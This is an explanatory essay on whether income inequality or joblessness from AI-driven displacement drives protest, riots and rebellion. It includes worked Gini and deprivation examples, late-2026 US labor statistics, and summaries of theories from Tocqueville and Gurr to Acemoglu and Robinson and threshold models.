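# Income Inequality, Mass Unemployment and Political Unrest

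## What inequality, deprivation, idleness and unrest mean, and how they are measured

Political unrest is collective challenge to authorities outside elections, through marches, strikes, riots and, at the extreme, armed rebellion. The idea that wide gaps between rich and poor cause unrest goes back at least to Aristotle's *Politics*, and social scientists have tested it with statistics since the 1960s. Artificial intelligence has raised a newer question about how displaced workers would act politically if machines took over much of the work that people now do for pay.

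Public discussion usually blends the claim that the income gap causes unrest with the claim that lack of work causes it. The two are easy to confuse because, in ordinary times, someone who loses a job also loses most of their income, so joblessness and inequality tend to rise together. But either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose machines do all the work in a country and every adult lives on the same generous government payment. If the income gap causes unrest, this country should be calm. If idleness causes it, the country should have unrest, and larger payments won't help. Now suppose every adult has a job, but a few earn a thousand times as much as the rest. In that country, the income gap should cause unrest if the first claim is true, but there should be calm if only idleness matters.

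The "idle" population here means working-age people who have neither a job nor a realistic prospect of one. The term implies no judgement of their character.

### Forms of unrest

A peaceful protest takes an afternoon of each participant's time. Strikers lose wages, and only people with jobs can strike. People who lost their jobs through mass displacement (the loss of work because a machine or program now does it) could therefore still protest in the street, but they could not strike. Riots are violent, short and mostly local. Armed rebellion needs recruits who give up normal life for months or years, plus weapons, money and somewhere to hide.

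For these reasons, a finding about civil war may not hold for protest. Opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by taking part, chiefly the wage from peaceful work, is high for a full-time fighter but very low for someone who marches on a Saturday. The strength of the state also matters differently, since rebels last longest where the government can't reach them, while protest is often most frequent where the government is secure enough to allow it. The same cause could plausibly raise one form of unrest and lower another. All forms depend on mobilization, the process by which discontented individuals become an organized group able to act, but a riot needs much less of it than a war. "Political instability" is a broader term that also covers coups, government collapse and the erosion of democratic rules, which can all happen without crowds taking part.

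Researchers usually identify civil wars by the number of deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a widely used Swedish source, records an armed conflict at 25 battle deaths in a year and a war at 1,000. Researchers count protests and riots mostly from news reports, so a country with many reporters and a free press will appear to have more unrest than a closed country with the same number of marches. Surveys avoid relying on news reports by asking people whether they have protested or would, but people can easily say they would protest and never do it.

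### Relative deprivation

If people react to inequality, they presumably do so through comparisons they make themselves, since most have never seen a national statistic on it. The standard name for the result is relative deprivation. The British sociologist W. G. Runciman gave the classic definition in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966). A person is relatively deprived of X when she does not have X, sees others as having it (who may include herself at an earlier or expected time), wants it, and thinks it feasible to have it.

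Poverty is not one of Runciman's four conditions. A lawyer who misses a partnership can meet all of them, while a hungry peasant who regards his lot as God's will can fail the last one, feasibility. The parenthesis in the second condition is important for automation because it covers both the worker who compares herself with her own past and the graduate who compares himself with the career he expected. If people came to believe that nobody like them would ever work again, the feasibility condition means they would no longer count as deprived of work, though they could still count as deprived of income. In practice, they might still feel deprived of work.

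Later psychologists made explicit two elements that Runciman's list only implies, a sense of deserving more and resentment at not getting it. The political scientist Ted Gurr built a theory of rebellion on a closely related idea. From here on, relative deprivation means judging that one has less than a chosen comparison group and less than one deserves, and resenting it.

Runciman also distinguished a person's grievance about his place within his group from his grievance about the group's place in society. Researchers make a similar distinction when they measure inequality. Vertical inequality is the difference in income or wealth between individuals or households, whatever group they belong to. Horizontal inequality is the difference in average income, wealth or power between groups, such as ethnic groups or regions. A country can have high vertical inequality and low horizontal inequality,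 or the reverse.

### A worked example

The usual measure of vertical inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). For national incomes after taxes and benefits it ranges from roughly 0.25 in the most equal countries to a little over 0.6 in South Africa. To compute it, take the gap between every pair of people, average the gaps, and divide by twice the mean income:

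$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\mu}\sum_i\sum_j |y_i - y_j|$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $\mu$ the mean income and $y_i$ the income of person $i$.

Suppose a society has five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The mean is 40. The ten pairwise gaps add up to 400, and the double sum counts each gap twice, which gives 800. Dividing 800 by 2 × 25 × 40 = 2,000 gives a Gini of 0.40.

*Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient*, a 1979 paper by the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki, connected the Gini to Runciman's idea. Yitzhaki defined a person's deprivation as the sum of the gaps between their income and that of each richer person, divided by the population. In the example, the poorest person's gaps are 10, 20, 30 and 90, which sum to 150, so her deprivation is 30. The richest person's deprivation is zero. The average over all five people is 16, which equals the mean income times the Gini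 (40 × 0.40). The two are always equal because the average adds up the same pairwise gaps as the Gini, counting each once, for the poorer person of the pair.

Now raise the top income from 100 to 200 and leave everyone else alone.

| Person's income | Deprivation when the top income is 100 | Deprivation when the top income is 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 22 | 42 |
| 30 | 16 | 36 |
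| 40 | 12 | 32 |
| Top | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 16 | 32 |

Nobody has become poorer, but the Gini has risen from 0.40 to 0.53 and average deprivation has doubled. The second-richest person's deprivation score has nearly tripled, the largest proportional increase of anyone's. This doesn't fit well with the idea that unrest starts among the very poorest.

The same five people show why these concepts need to be kept separate. If the three poorest belong to one ethnic group and the two richest to another, the group averages are 20 and 70. If the person with 40 is in one group and the other four people are in another, both groups average 40. The Gini is 0.40 either way, so it can't show this difference. If the person with 40 loses his job and gets no benefits, his income falls to zero and the Gini rises to 0.55. If a benefit replaces his whole wage, the Gini stays at 0.40 even though a fifth of the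 society is out of work. Real countries fall between these two cases, which is largely why it is hard to separate the two claims using their data.

Yitzhaki's index is calculated from incomes alone. It measures how deprived people would feel if each of them compared himself with everyone richer and minded every dollar of the gap equally, which is a strong assumption. If the four poorer people compare themselves only with one another, the poorest person's score is 15 (gaps totalling 60, divided by four people), whatever happens to the top income. *Inequality, Social Comparison, and Relative Deprivation* (Panning, 1983) presents a formal model of this problem. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether the relationship between inequality and instability is linear or curved, and Panning's model can produce both, under different conditions. In both cases less inequality means less deprivation,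 but a change in how much people compare themselves with others can also shift deprivation substantially, even if incomes stay the same.

### What different kinds of study can show

Most of the evidence on inequality and unrest is correlational, such as comparisons of whether countries or cities with a higher Gini have more riots. A correlation is a fair basis for prediction, but it can't establish cause. Riots may drive out business and widen the income gap, or a corrupt government may produce both. A natural experiment uses an accident of nature or policy to compare people who were otherwise alike, such as those in two neighboring districts when frost destroys the harvest in only one. If the districts really were alike, the later difference in unrest is an effect of the frost, though the finding may apply only to that kind of loss in that kind of place. An instrumental variable is a factor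 that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Researchers often use rainfall in farming countries, where it changes incomes, to test whether the resulting differences in income are associated with fighting. This method requires that rain affect fighting only through income, but rain also turns roads to mud and keeps both armies and protesters at home. No statistical test can fully settle whether the requirement is met. In a randomized trial, the researcher assigns the cause by lottery, for example by giving jobs or cash to some applicants and not others. This is the most reliable way to learn how the jobs or cash affected those applicants. It is much less informative about what happens when a whole country gains or loses work at once, because wages, prices and politics would then change too. No one can assign a Gini coefficient to a country by lottery,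 so the claim about inequality will probably always rest on weaker research designs than the claim about work.

### Where displacement stands in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It was 2.4 percent among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, whose desk work AI might seem to threaten most. Both rates are low by historical standards.

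These figures are also less encouraging than they look. Over the year the number of unemployed people fell by about 913,000, but the number of employed people also fell, by 123,000. The labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, therefore shrank by about a million. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that economists call this a fall in unemployment for the wrong reason, and adds that hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose about 3.7 percent. Rainey also quotes an economist who read the same report as a sign of full employment, with hardly anyone left to hire. AI is not an obvious cause, since the share of adults in the labor force has barely moved since January and most of the fall came before that.

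The official rate leaves out many people without work, because the bureau counts people as unemployed only if they are available and have looked for a job in the past four weeks. In November, another 5.5 million people wanted a job but did not meet that test. Adding them would raise the rate from 4.0 to about 7 percent. The idle population in the sense used here is smaller. The nearest official categories are people who have been jobless for 27 weeks or more (1.9 million) and "discouraged workers", who have stopped looking because they believe there are no jobs for them (328,000). Together they make up less than 1 percent of the population aged 16 and over.

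Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers have typically laid off or discharged more than 1.5 million people a month in recent years. As Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, the count includes only announced cuts for which the company named AI as the reason, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The count could also overstate AI's role, because "AI" may be a more flattering explanation to give investors than weak sales. Using a model, Goldman estimated in June that the net loss was about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. The announcements have also been erratic. Lichtenberg cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that show a record 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May and 1,265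 in October.

The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, while employment in the other three grew about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other three groups, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms rose by 6 percent. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than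 firing more, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright instead of to help with it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured an effect of AI. The findings show a correlation, as defined above, which other causes could partly explain. The gap narrows when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT existed, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP firms, which are larger than average, than in national surveys. Other findings strengthen the case that AI contributed. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so higher interest rates are a poor explanation. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United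 States and Britain. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

If so, the first people affected are mostly people who never got the job. Unlike the laid-off workers in much of the older research, they have no lost wage to compare with, only an expected one. They may not be the worst off. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's work on people who do lose jobs found the biggest losses among workers aged 35 and older.

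The evidence on income shares is firmer, but its link to AI is looser. The labor share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had been 66.2 percent in late 1960. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the decline, most of which came long before generative AI. Since 2010 the share has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent. Workers' combined income has also fallen below half of GDP for the first time since 1929, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). In 1929, the first year in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), employees' compensation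 was 49.5 percent of gross domestic income, a measure close to GDP.

A falling labor share differs from rising inequality between people, because chief executives' salaries count as labor income and retired teachers' pension funds collect profits. The think tank ITIF also argues, in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, that part of what workers seem to have lost went to homeowners, as the rent that statisticians assume they pay themselves. This imputed rent helped rental income grow 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew 68 percent. The worked example shows how a falling labor share and rising inequality can still be connected. If the person with 100 is an owner who lives on profits and the other four are his employees, the labor share is 50 percent. If his income then doubles while every wage stays the same, the labor share drops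 to 33 percent and everyone's deprivation rises except his own.

Many economists think that much larger changes may be coming. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). As quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), it warns of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", and lists "large-scale job displacement" among the risks. Nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The letter is good evidence that serious people across the political spectrum are concerned about the possibility, but it describes what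 "may" or "could" happen and is not a forecast.

Goldman economist Joseph Briggs projects that AI could displace one worker in 11, and finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If that is right, steady employment figures in a growing economy are weak evidence that such layoffs won't come later. One in 11 is about 15 million Americans. If they all lost their jobs at once and none found another, a much harsher scenario than any Goldman projects, unemployment would be close to 13 percent, above the 2009 peak of 10 percent and about half the 1933 level.

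There have already been attacks linked to opposition to AI, but AI has not yet put millions of people out of work. Any evidence about how people would react if it did has to come from those who lost work in smaller numbers, for other reasons, or for a shorter time.

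## Theories of when deprived people revolt

Theorists disagree about why people revolt, and the answer affects whether evidence from small or temporary job losses applies to large and permanent ones. Some start from how aggrieved people are. Others largely take grievance for granted and ask who can organize, or what a rebel stands to gain and lose.

### Rising expectations and sharp falls

The French writer Tocqueville, in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, came close to arguing the reverse of the simplest theory, which is that people revolt once life gets bad enough. He wrote that France grew richer at least as fast in the twenty years before the Revolution as in any period after it. Trade doubled, tax officials became gentler, and the crown spent more on relief for the poor. The places that had improved most became the centers of the Revolution. Around Paris,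 peasants' property was more secure than elsewhere, and forced labor had disappeared long before 1789. People fought longest and hardest against the Revolution near the mouth of the Loire and in Brittany, where the old institutions had changed least.

Tocqueville's explanation is that people put up with an evil while it seems inevitable and find it intolerable once they can hope to escape it. About a century later, Runciman included a similar feasibility condition in his definition of relative deprivation. Each reform also made the remaining abuses stand out more. Many of the most determined reformers were merchants, manufacturers and holders of government debt, who usually support whatever government is in power. By 1789 the state owed its creditors nearly 600 million francs, so its bad bookkeeping had become a disaster for a great many families.

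The regional comparison is weaker than it looks because Paris differed from Brittany in far more than its taxes, and the peasants who rose in the west in 1793 were angry about conscription and the treatment of their priests. The failed harvest of 1788 had also just interrupted the prosperity, and bread was very expensive by the summer of 1789.

The political scientist James Davies argued in *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962) that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp fall. During the good years, people come to expect more every year, and their expectations keep rising after incomes start to fall. Suppose income starts at 100 and grows 3 percent a year for twenty years, to 181. If it then falls by a fifth, people have 145 in a year when they expected 186. They are still 45 percent better off than when they started, but they have 41 less than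 they expected. People whose income had always been 145 would not feel that gap. The theory is known as the "J-curve" because the income line on a chart looks like a J tipped on its face.

Davies's cases included Russia in 1917 and Egypt in 1952. He picked them because revolutions happened there, so they can't show how often the same pattern occurs without a revolution. The United States after 1929, for example, had an extreme J-curve and no revolution. In *Income Growth and Revolutions*, Knutsen (2014) tested the theory on 150 countries between 1919 and 2003. Revolutions were more common after J-curves, but largely because a J-curve ends in an economic crisis. The long rise beforehand, which is the distinctive part of the theory, seems to add little to the risk.

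But national growth figures can't show individual losses. Automation could raise a country's average income while ending the careers of a large minority of workers, and this would look like a good period in data like Knutsen's.

Ted Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970) treats the J-curve as one of several ways a gap can open between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. Gurr called the J-curve "progressive" deprivation. In "decremental" deprivation, expectations stay put and the means of meeting them shrink, as for an experienced accountant whose firm replaces her with software. In "aspirational" deprivation, expectations rise and the means don't follow, as for students who hear for years that a degree leads to an office job and then graduate into a hiring freeze. (Peter Turchin's "elite overproduction", meaning more people trained for top positions than there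 are positions, is a relative of this idea.)

In Gurr's theory, deprivation first makes people discontented. They then direct their discontent at political authorities, and some of them eventually turn to violence. The sequence can stop at any point. A discontented accountant, for example, may blame herself, her manager or a software company. If she blames the government, she may just vote against it. Gurr also expected the worst violence where rebels and government were about equally strong, since a much stronger government deters attack and a much weaker one falls quickly.

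Forty years later, in *Why Men Rebel Redux*, Gurr still wanted to start from individuals and what they resent, but he was less attached to the concept of relative deprivation. In later work he had instead written of "grievances" and a "sense of injustice". This looser wording is easier to accept but harder to test, because people can feel an injustice without comparing themselves with anyone.

### Grievance is common and organization is scarce

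Deprivation is far more common than unrest, so it is not enough on its own to cause revolt. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) concluded that grievance is a poor explanation of when movements appear, because nearly every society has enough grievance to support a movement. Money, staff, meeting places and contacts are much scarcer, and they often come from sympathizers who don't share the grievance. A skilled organizer can even create a grievance that few people felt before.

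The sociologist Charles Tilly made a similar argument about revolutions, which he saw as contests between organized groups that each claim to govern. One of his examples is the Sicilian revolution of 1848 and 1849. The new leaders tried modest liberal reforms, while others demanded land and still others resisted any government interference. The return of the king's troops did not reunite them. The National Guard dissolved as the troops advanced, and by May 1849 the revolution was over. Discontent was still widespread in Sicily, but no group was able to act on it. *Hardship and Collective Violence in France, 1830 to 1960* (1972), which Tilly wrote with David Snyder, found that bad years for prices and production predicted violence poorly, and that government repression and struggles for national power predicted it better.

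The claim that there is always enough grievance is too strong if taken literally. It may hold for ordinary economic ups and downs but fail for a shock ten times as large. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, took the more moderate position that organization matters most but discontent still counts. Political opportunity, such as a divided government or weaker policing, also matters. *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* compared how well models based on grievance, modernization, resources and opportunity predicted major nonviolent uprisings, including in cases not used to fit the models, and found that the opportunity model did best.

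These theories suggest that losing work may make it harder for people to organize. A job puts people with the same complaint in one building every day, often with a union that collects dues and keeps a membership list. Mass displacement would remove much of this just as grievances rose. The unemployed would have more free time, and they have phones, but it is unclear whether these can substitute for a union.

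### Inequality as a reason to give up

The organizational theories treat the income gap as a background condition. Relative power theory, which Robert Goodin and John Dryzek proposed in 1980, holds that the gap itself makes poorer people less politically active. On this account, people take part in politics when they think they have a decent chance of winning. Money buys lobbyists and advertising and funds campaign donations, so a richer elite wins more often, and poorer people notice this and stop trying.

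This contradicts what Cole (2018), in *Poor and powerless*, calls conflict theories, which predict that a wider gap gives the two sides more to fight over and so moves both to act. Solt (2015), in *Economic Inequality and Nonviolent Protest*, compared the two predictions using four waves of the European Social Survey. Where inequality was greater, everyone below the top fifth of incomes was less likely to take part in peaceful protest.

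Part of the reason may be psychological. In *The Social Origins of Authoritarianism*, Solt (2012) found that people of all incomes had more respect for authority in more unequal countries. Solt suggests that living with hierarchy every day makes it seem natural. People who see it that way would not meet Runciman's conditions for relative deprivation, however little they had, because they would not think a larger share was feasible and might not even want one.

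The protest finding is little help in predicting what would happen in a country whose income gap suddenly widened. Kołczyńska (2020), in *Changes or Cross‐National Differences?*, used eight waves of the same survey to separate differences between countries from changes within them. Most of the apparent effect of inequality came from differences between countries. Unequal European countries also tend to differ from equal ones in wealth, unions and democratic history, and any of these could explain why people in the unequal countries protest less.

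Cole's own evidence concerns an earlier step, whether inequality reduces the political power of the poor. In data on up to 136 countries from 1981 to 2011, higher income inequality was associated with less power for the poor, in democracies as well as dictatorships. An instrumental-variable analysis produced the same result. But the measure of power is a rating by country experts, on a five-step scale from the rich having a virtual monopoly on power to having no advantage. Experts may rate a country lower simply because they know it is very unequal, and no instrumental variable would correct this. There are also exceptions, such as nineteenth-century Colombia, where a study cited by Cole found that political office was less concentrated in towns with more concentrated land ownership.

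Relative power theory is mostly about voting, campaigning and lawful protest. It doesn't predict whether people who have given up on those will withdraw from politics permanently or conclude that violence is the only option left.

### When mobilization turns violent

Justino (2022), in *Revisiting the links between economic inequality and political violence*, tries to settle when deprived people revolt by also asking whether the rich and poor (or two ethnic groups) are cooperative or hostile towards each other, and whether the members of each group can coordinate among themselves.

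Where groups cooperate and each is well organized, inequality leads to petitions, unions and legal demonstrations. Groups that cooperate but are badly organized make only scattered, informal demands. Hostility between well-organized groups produces organized violence, up to civil war. Hostility between disorganized groups produces riots that soon die down, or shifting local fighting like that in Somalia and eastern Congo.

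Inequality affects both conditions. It can make groups hostile, especially when they live apart, but common interests can outweigh this effect. Despite large differences in income, some Hindu and Muslim communities in India stayed at peace for generations because they traded with each other. Inequality within a group also makes coordination harder, since members quarrel over who gets what. In Tanzania, groups in more unequal communities met less often and reported more misuse of funds.

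Whether deprived people revolt also depends on the state. A strong democracy can settle disputes through courts, elections and spending, while a strong autocracy can suppress nearly all mobilization for a while. But repression sometimes unites the opposition instead. In El Salvador, peasants who had begun in Bible study groups and farm unions came to support an armed insurgency, partly because government violence convinced them that the state was unjust.

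This scheme helps classify conflicts more than predict them. Hostility and coordination are easiest to recognize after the fighting has begun, and Justino says that nobody knows at what level of inequality cooperation breaks down. The scheme is still useful because it shows that the strong unions that make a protest movement possible also make it more likely to stay peaceful, provided that the two sides have a common interest to protect. If employers no longer needed employees, the two sides would lose a large common interest.

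### What a rebel gives up

Economists usually begin with an individual's choice. In 1968 Gary Becker modeled crime as an alternative to paid work, and in 1991 Herschel Grossman applied the same reasoning to rebellion. Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009), in *Do Working Men Rebel?*, give a compact version. Each potential rebel has a threshold wage above which he would rather work than fight. The threshold is high for a committed believer and low for someone who is afraid of being shot. If there are $N$ potential rebels and $F(w)$ is the share of them who would prefer work at wage $w$, then

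$$\text{number of rebels} = N\,(1 - F(w))$$

A higher wage attracts more people into work, so $F(w)$ rises and the number of rebels falls.

Suppose there are 10,000 potential rebels, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 200. At a wage of 150, 7,500 prefer work and 2,500 rebel. If the wage drops to 100, 5,000 rebel. If the wage instead stays at 150 but a random fifth of the 10,000 lose any chance of a job, 500 of these 2,000 would have rebelled anyway. The other 1,500 now give up no wage by joining, so the total rises to 4,000.

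The formula doesn't include the incomes of the rich, so if top incomes double while wages and jobs stay the same, the predicted number of rebels doesn't change unless rebels expect to loot those gains. Of all the theories here, this one most clearly supports the claim that idleness causes unrest and offers the least support for the claim that inequality does.

The theory also implies that a government benefit people receive whatever they do would not deter rebellion as a wage does, because a rebel would receive it too. A benefit has that effect only if he would lose it by joining or getting caught. The prospect of a future wage can also deter. Berman and colleagues point out that someone who is out of work may still stay away from an insurgency because an arrest would ruin his chances of a good job later. A worker laid off in a recession has that reason for caution, but one who believes that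 nobody will ever hire her again does not, which suggests that permanent displacement would raise the risk of rebellion more than a recession of the same size.

This argument depends on three strong assumptions. Rebellion has to be a full-time occupation, so that a person can't hold a job and fight as well. It has to be low-skilled, so that rebels want the people who lose ordinary jobs. And rebel groups have to be short of recruits, since otherwise extra volunteers would make no difference. These assumptions are plausible for a large guerrilla army, but they poorly describe a bombing campaign by a few trained specialists. The first also fails for a Saturday march, which people can attend without giving up their jobs.

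Unemployment can also reduce violence in other ways. In a poor area, the army can buy more information about insurgents with the same money. A booming area has more for armed groups to steal. Some people may fight for a cause only after they have fed their families. Checkpoints can both reduce attacks and destroy jobs, so unemployment could accompany lower violence without causing it. When Berman and colleagues tested the model in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, places with higher unemployment had, if anything, fewer attacks on government forces.

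### The threat of revolution

*Our Argument*, a chapter of Acemoglu and Robinson's (2006) book on the origins of dictatorship and democracy, describes a government that responds to the threat of revolt, which the opportunity-cost model leaves out. A rich elite rules, and a poor majority can sometimes threaten to overthrow it. The elite can make concessions, share power or use force. The book's formal chapters, beginning with *Democratic Politics*, model this as a short game.

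Let the rich be a fraction $\delta$ of the population with a share $\theta$ of total income, and let mean income be $\bar{y}$. The poor share the rest, so each of them has

$$y_p = \frac{(1-\theta)\,\bar{y}}{1-\delta}$$

A revolution destroys a fraction $\mu$ of output, and the poor divide what remains, so each would get $(1-\mu)\bar{y}/(1-\delta)$. The two expressions differ only in $\theta$ and $\mu$. Revolution therefore tempts the poor whenever

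$$\theta > \mu$$

or, in words, whenever the rich hold a larger share of income than a revolution would destroy.

Suppose the rich are a fifth of the population and hold 60 percent of income, mean income is 100, and revolution would destroy half of output. Each rich person has 300 and each poor person has 50. After a revolution the poor would share all the remaining output, so each would have 50/0.8 = 62.5 and would gain by revolting. The rich can prevent this with a flat tax on all incomes that the state pays back in equal amounts to everyone. If collecting the tax wastes nothing, a rate of 25 percent is enough. Each poor person pays 12.5, receives 25 and ends up with 62.5, the same as after a revolution, and the book assumes that people who would do equally well either way don't revolt. Each rich person keeps 250, far more than the zero the model assumes they would have after a revolution.

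If the rich's share of income rises to 70 percent, each poor person has only 37.5, and the tax needed to prevent a revolt rises to 40 percent. Each rich person is again left with 250. Once the threat of revolt is real, the rich gain nothing from greater inequality, because they have to give up the whole increase.

The condition also shows that the Gini coefficient is an imperfect measure of the risk of revolution. In a society with two income levels, the Gini is $\theta - \delta$, or 0.40 here. If the rich were instead 5 percent of the population with 45 percent of income, the Gini would also be 0.40, but a revolution that destroyed half of output would leave the poor worse off. The condition does not depend on average income, so doubling everyone's income would not change the incentive to revolt.

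Unemployment enters the model less directly. If displaced workers' wages go to the owners of the machines, $\theta$ rises and so does the threat of revolt, unless taxes on the owners replace those wages in full. A slump can also leave people with less to lose by revolting. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson say the threat is greatest at times such as recessions.

### Why promises fail and votes succeed

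A tax that redistributes income to the poor fails as an answer to the threat of revolt when that threat is temporary, as it usually is. Strikes end, leaders go to prison and crowds get tired, so the rich know they may be safe again by next year.

In the book, higher taxes waste income by discouraging work and investment. Suppose that a tax at rate $\tau$ wastes $\tau^2/2$ of mean income. A poor person's income after tax and payments is then $50 + 50\tau - 50\tau^2$. It is highest at a tax of 50 percent, when it equals 62.5, the same income the person would get from a revolution. Above that rate, the added waste would outweigh what the poor gained from more redistribution.

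Now suppose that the poor are strong this year and will be weak next year. Revolution would give each of them 62.5 in both years, or 125 in total. If the rich set a tax of 50 percent this year, each poor person gets 62.5 now but only 50 next year, because nobody can then force the rich to keep the tax and they drop it. That makes 112.5 in total, and the rich can't make up the difference in advance because no tax rate gives the poor more than 62.5 in a single year. The rich can promise to keep the tax, but the poor know that next year the rich will lose nothing by breaking that promise.

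Extending the vote lets the poor, who are four-fifths of the voters, set the tax. They would choose 50 percent every year, so they get their 125 without a revolution. Each rich person keeps 187.5 a year, much less than 300, but the rich have given up power to avoid getting nothing. Democracy lasts because overthrowing it is costly and because parties and unions form that have a stake in defending it.

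The rich can use repression instead of granting democracy, and a wider income gap makes repression more attractive to them. If the rich held 70 percent of income, voters would choose a tax of 62.5 percent. Democracy would then cost each rich person about 176 a year, compared with 112.5 in the base example. It would also leave each poor person with about 57, so in this case even giving them the vote would not prevent a revolt. For reasons like these, Acemoglu and Robinson expect democratization to be most likely at middling levels of inequality, because there is little pressure for it in very equal societies and the elite prefers repression in very unequal ones.

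Whether the rich choose force also depends on what they own. Factory owners depend on workers' cooperation and lose a lot from disorder. Landowners lose less and are easier to tax, so they have more reason to use force. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why revolutions have mostly occurred in farming societies such as Russia, Mexico and China. Owners of automated factories with automated security might have incentives closer to those of landowners.

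The historical cases fit the model reasonably well. Sweden widened the vote in 1909 after a broad suffrage movement and a demonstration strike. South Africa's white government chose repression for decades before it gave way. But cases in which reform followed unrest can't show how often rulers waited out unrest without reforming. The model also deals with countries where the poor can't vote. Where everyone already can, rulers can't prevent a revolt by extending the vote, and democracy protects against revolt only if voting brings the poor some benefit. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that citizens may revolt if they expect the elite to capture democracy. If Cole is right that inequality weakens the poor within democracies, rising inequality could slowly undo the commitment that made democracy a solution to unrest.

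### From a shared interest to a crowd

Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, objects to the model's assumption that a group will do what would benefit it. North Koreans would presumably gain a great deal from a change of government, yet they have not overthrown theirs.

Suppose that in the base example, taking part in the revolution leaves each person 5 worse off because of lost earnings, effort and danger. If the revolution succeeds, a participant ends up with 57.5 and a person who stayed at home has 62.5. If it fails, the participant has 45 and the other person has 50. One person among millions hardly affects whether it succeeds, so each person does better by staying at home, and nobody revolts. Losing a job makes the 5 smaller, but staying at home is still better as long as the amount is above zero.

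The book discusses this problem at length and then sets it aside by treating "the poor" as a single player. In practice, movements solve it by giving people a separate reason to take part. In Vietnam, the Communists gave land to peasants who cooperated, although they would have preferred collective farms. Conviction can also be a reason to take part. Someone who values taking part at 3 will not join at a cost of 5, but will join if she loses her job and the cost falls to 2. Unemployment can therefore bring in people with only moderately strong convictions, so the grievance and opportunity-cost theories are more compatible than they first appear.

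The condition $\theta > \mu$ is therefore best read as a test of whether the poor would gain from a revolution if they could act together, not as a prediction of when they will do so.

### Why unrest is sudden

The risk of joining also depends on how many others have joined, since the police can arrest ten people more easily than ten thousand. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows that, as a result, two almost equally angry crowds can behave very differently. In its example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot regardless of the others, a second will riot if at least one other person does, a third needs two others, and so on up to a person who needs ninety-nine. The first person starts, the second joins, then the third, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, nobody joins the first.

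In this model, job losses can greatly enlarge a riot or have no effect, depending on who loses work. Suppose the fifty most cautious people in the second crowd lose their jobs and become so angry that each now needs only ten companions to riot. There is still only one rioter. If instead a single person loses his job and now needs one companion rather than two, all 100 people riot.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, adds that nobody can see the thresholds. People who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so the government seems more popular than it is, even to its enemies. A minor event can then make the opposition look slightly larger, which leads a few more people to show their dislike, and the government's apparent support collapses. Within months of the article's publication, the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in roughly this way, to the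 surprise of most experts.

If these models are right, even perfect data on incomes and jobs would predict the timing of unrest badly. A long calm is also poor evidence that people are content. Averages over many cases may still be informative, since a population with lower thresholds will have more large cascades over time.

The theories make different predictions about the income gap and work. The middle column of the table covers the case where top incomes rise while everyone keeps their job and wage, and the right-hand column covers the case where many people lose their jobs.

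| Theory | A wider income gap | More people without work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising expectations and the J-curve | Little effect unless people had expected to share in the gains | More unrest if the loss is sudden and follows good years |
| Gurr's relative deprivation | More discontent if people compare themselves with the rich and think the gap unfair | More discontent, and violence only if people blame the authorities and can challenge them |
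| Resource mobilization | Little effect by itself | Less unrest if unions and workplaces disappear, more if an existing organization takes up the cause |
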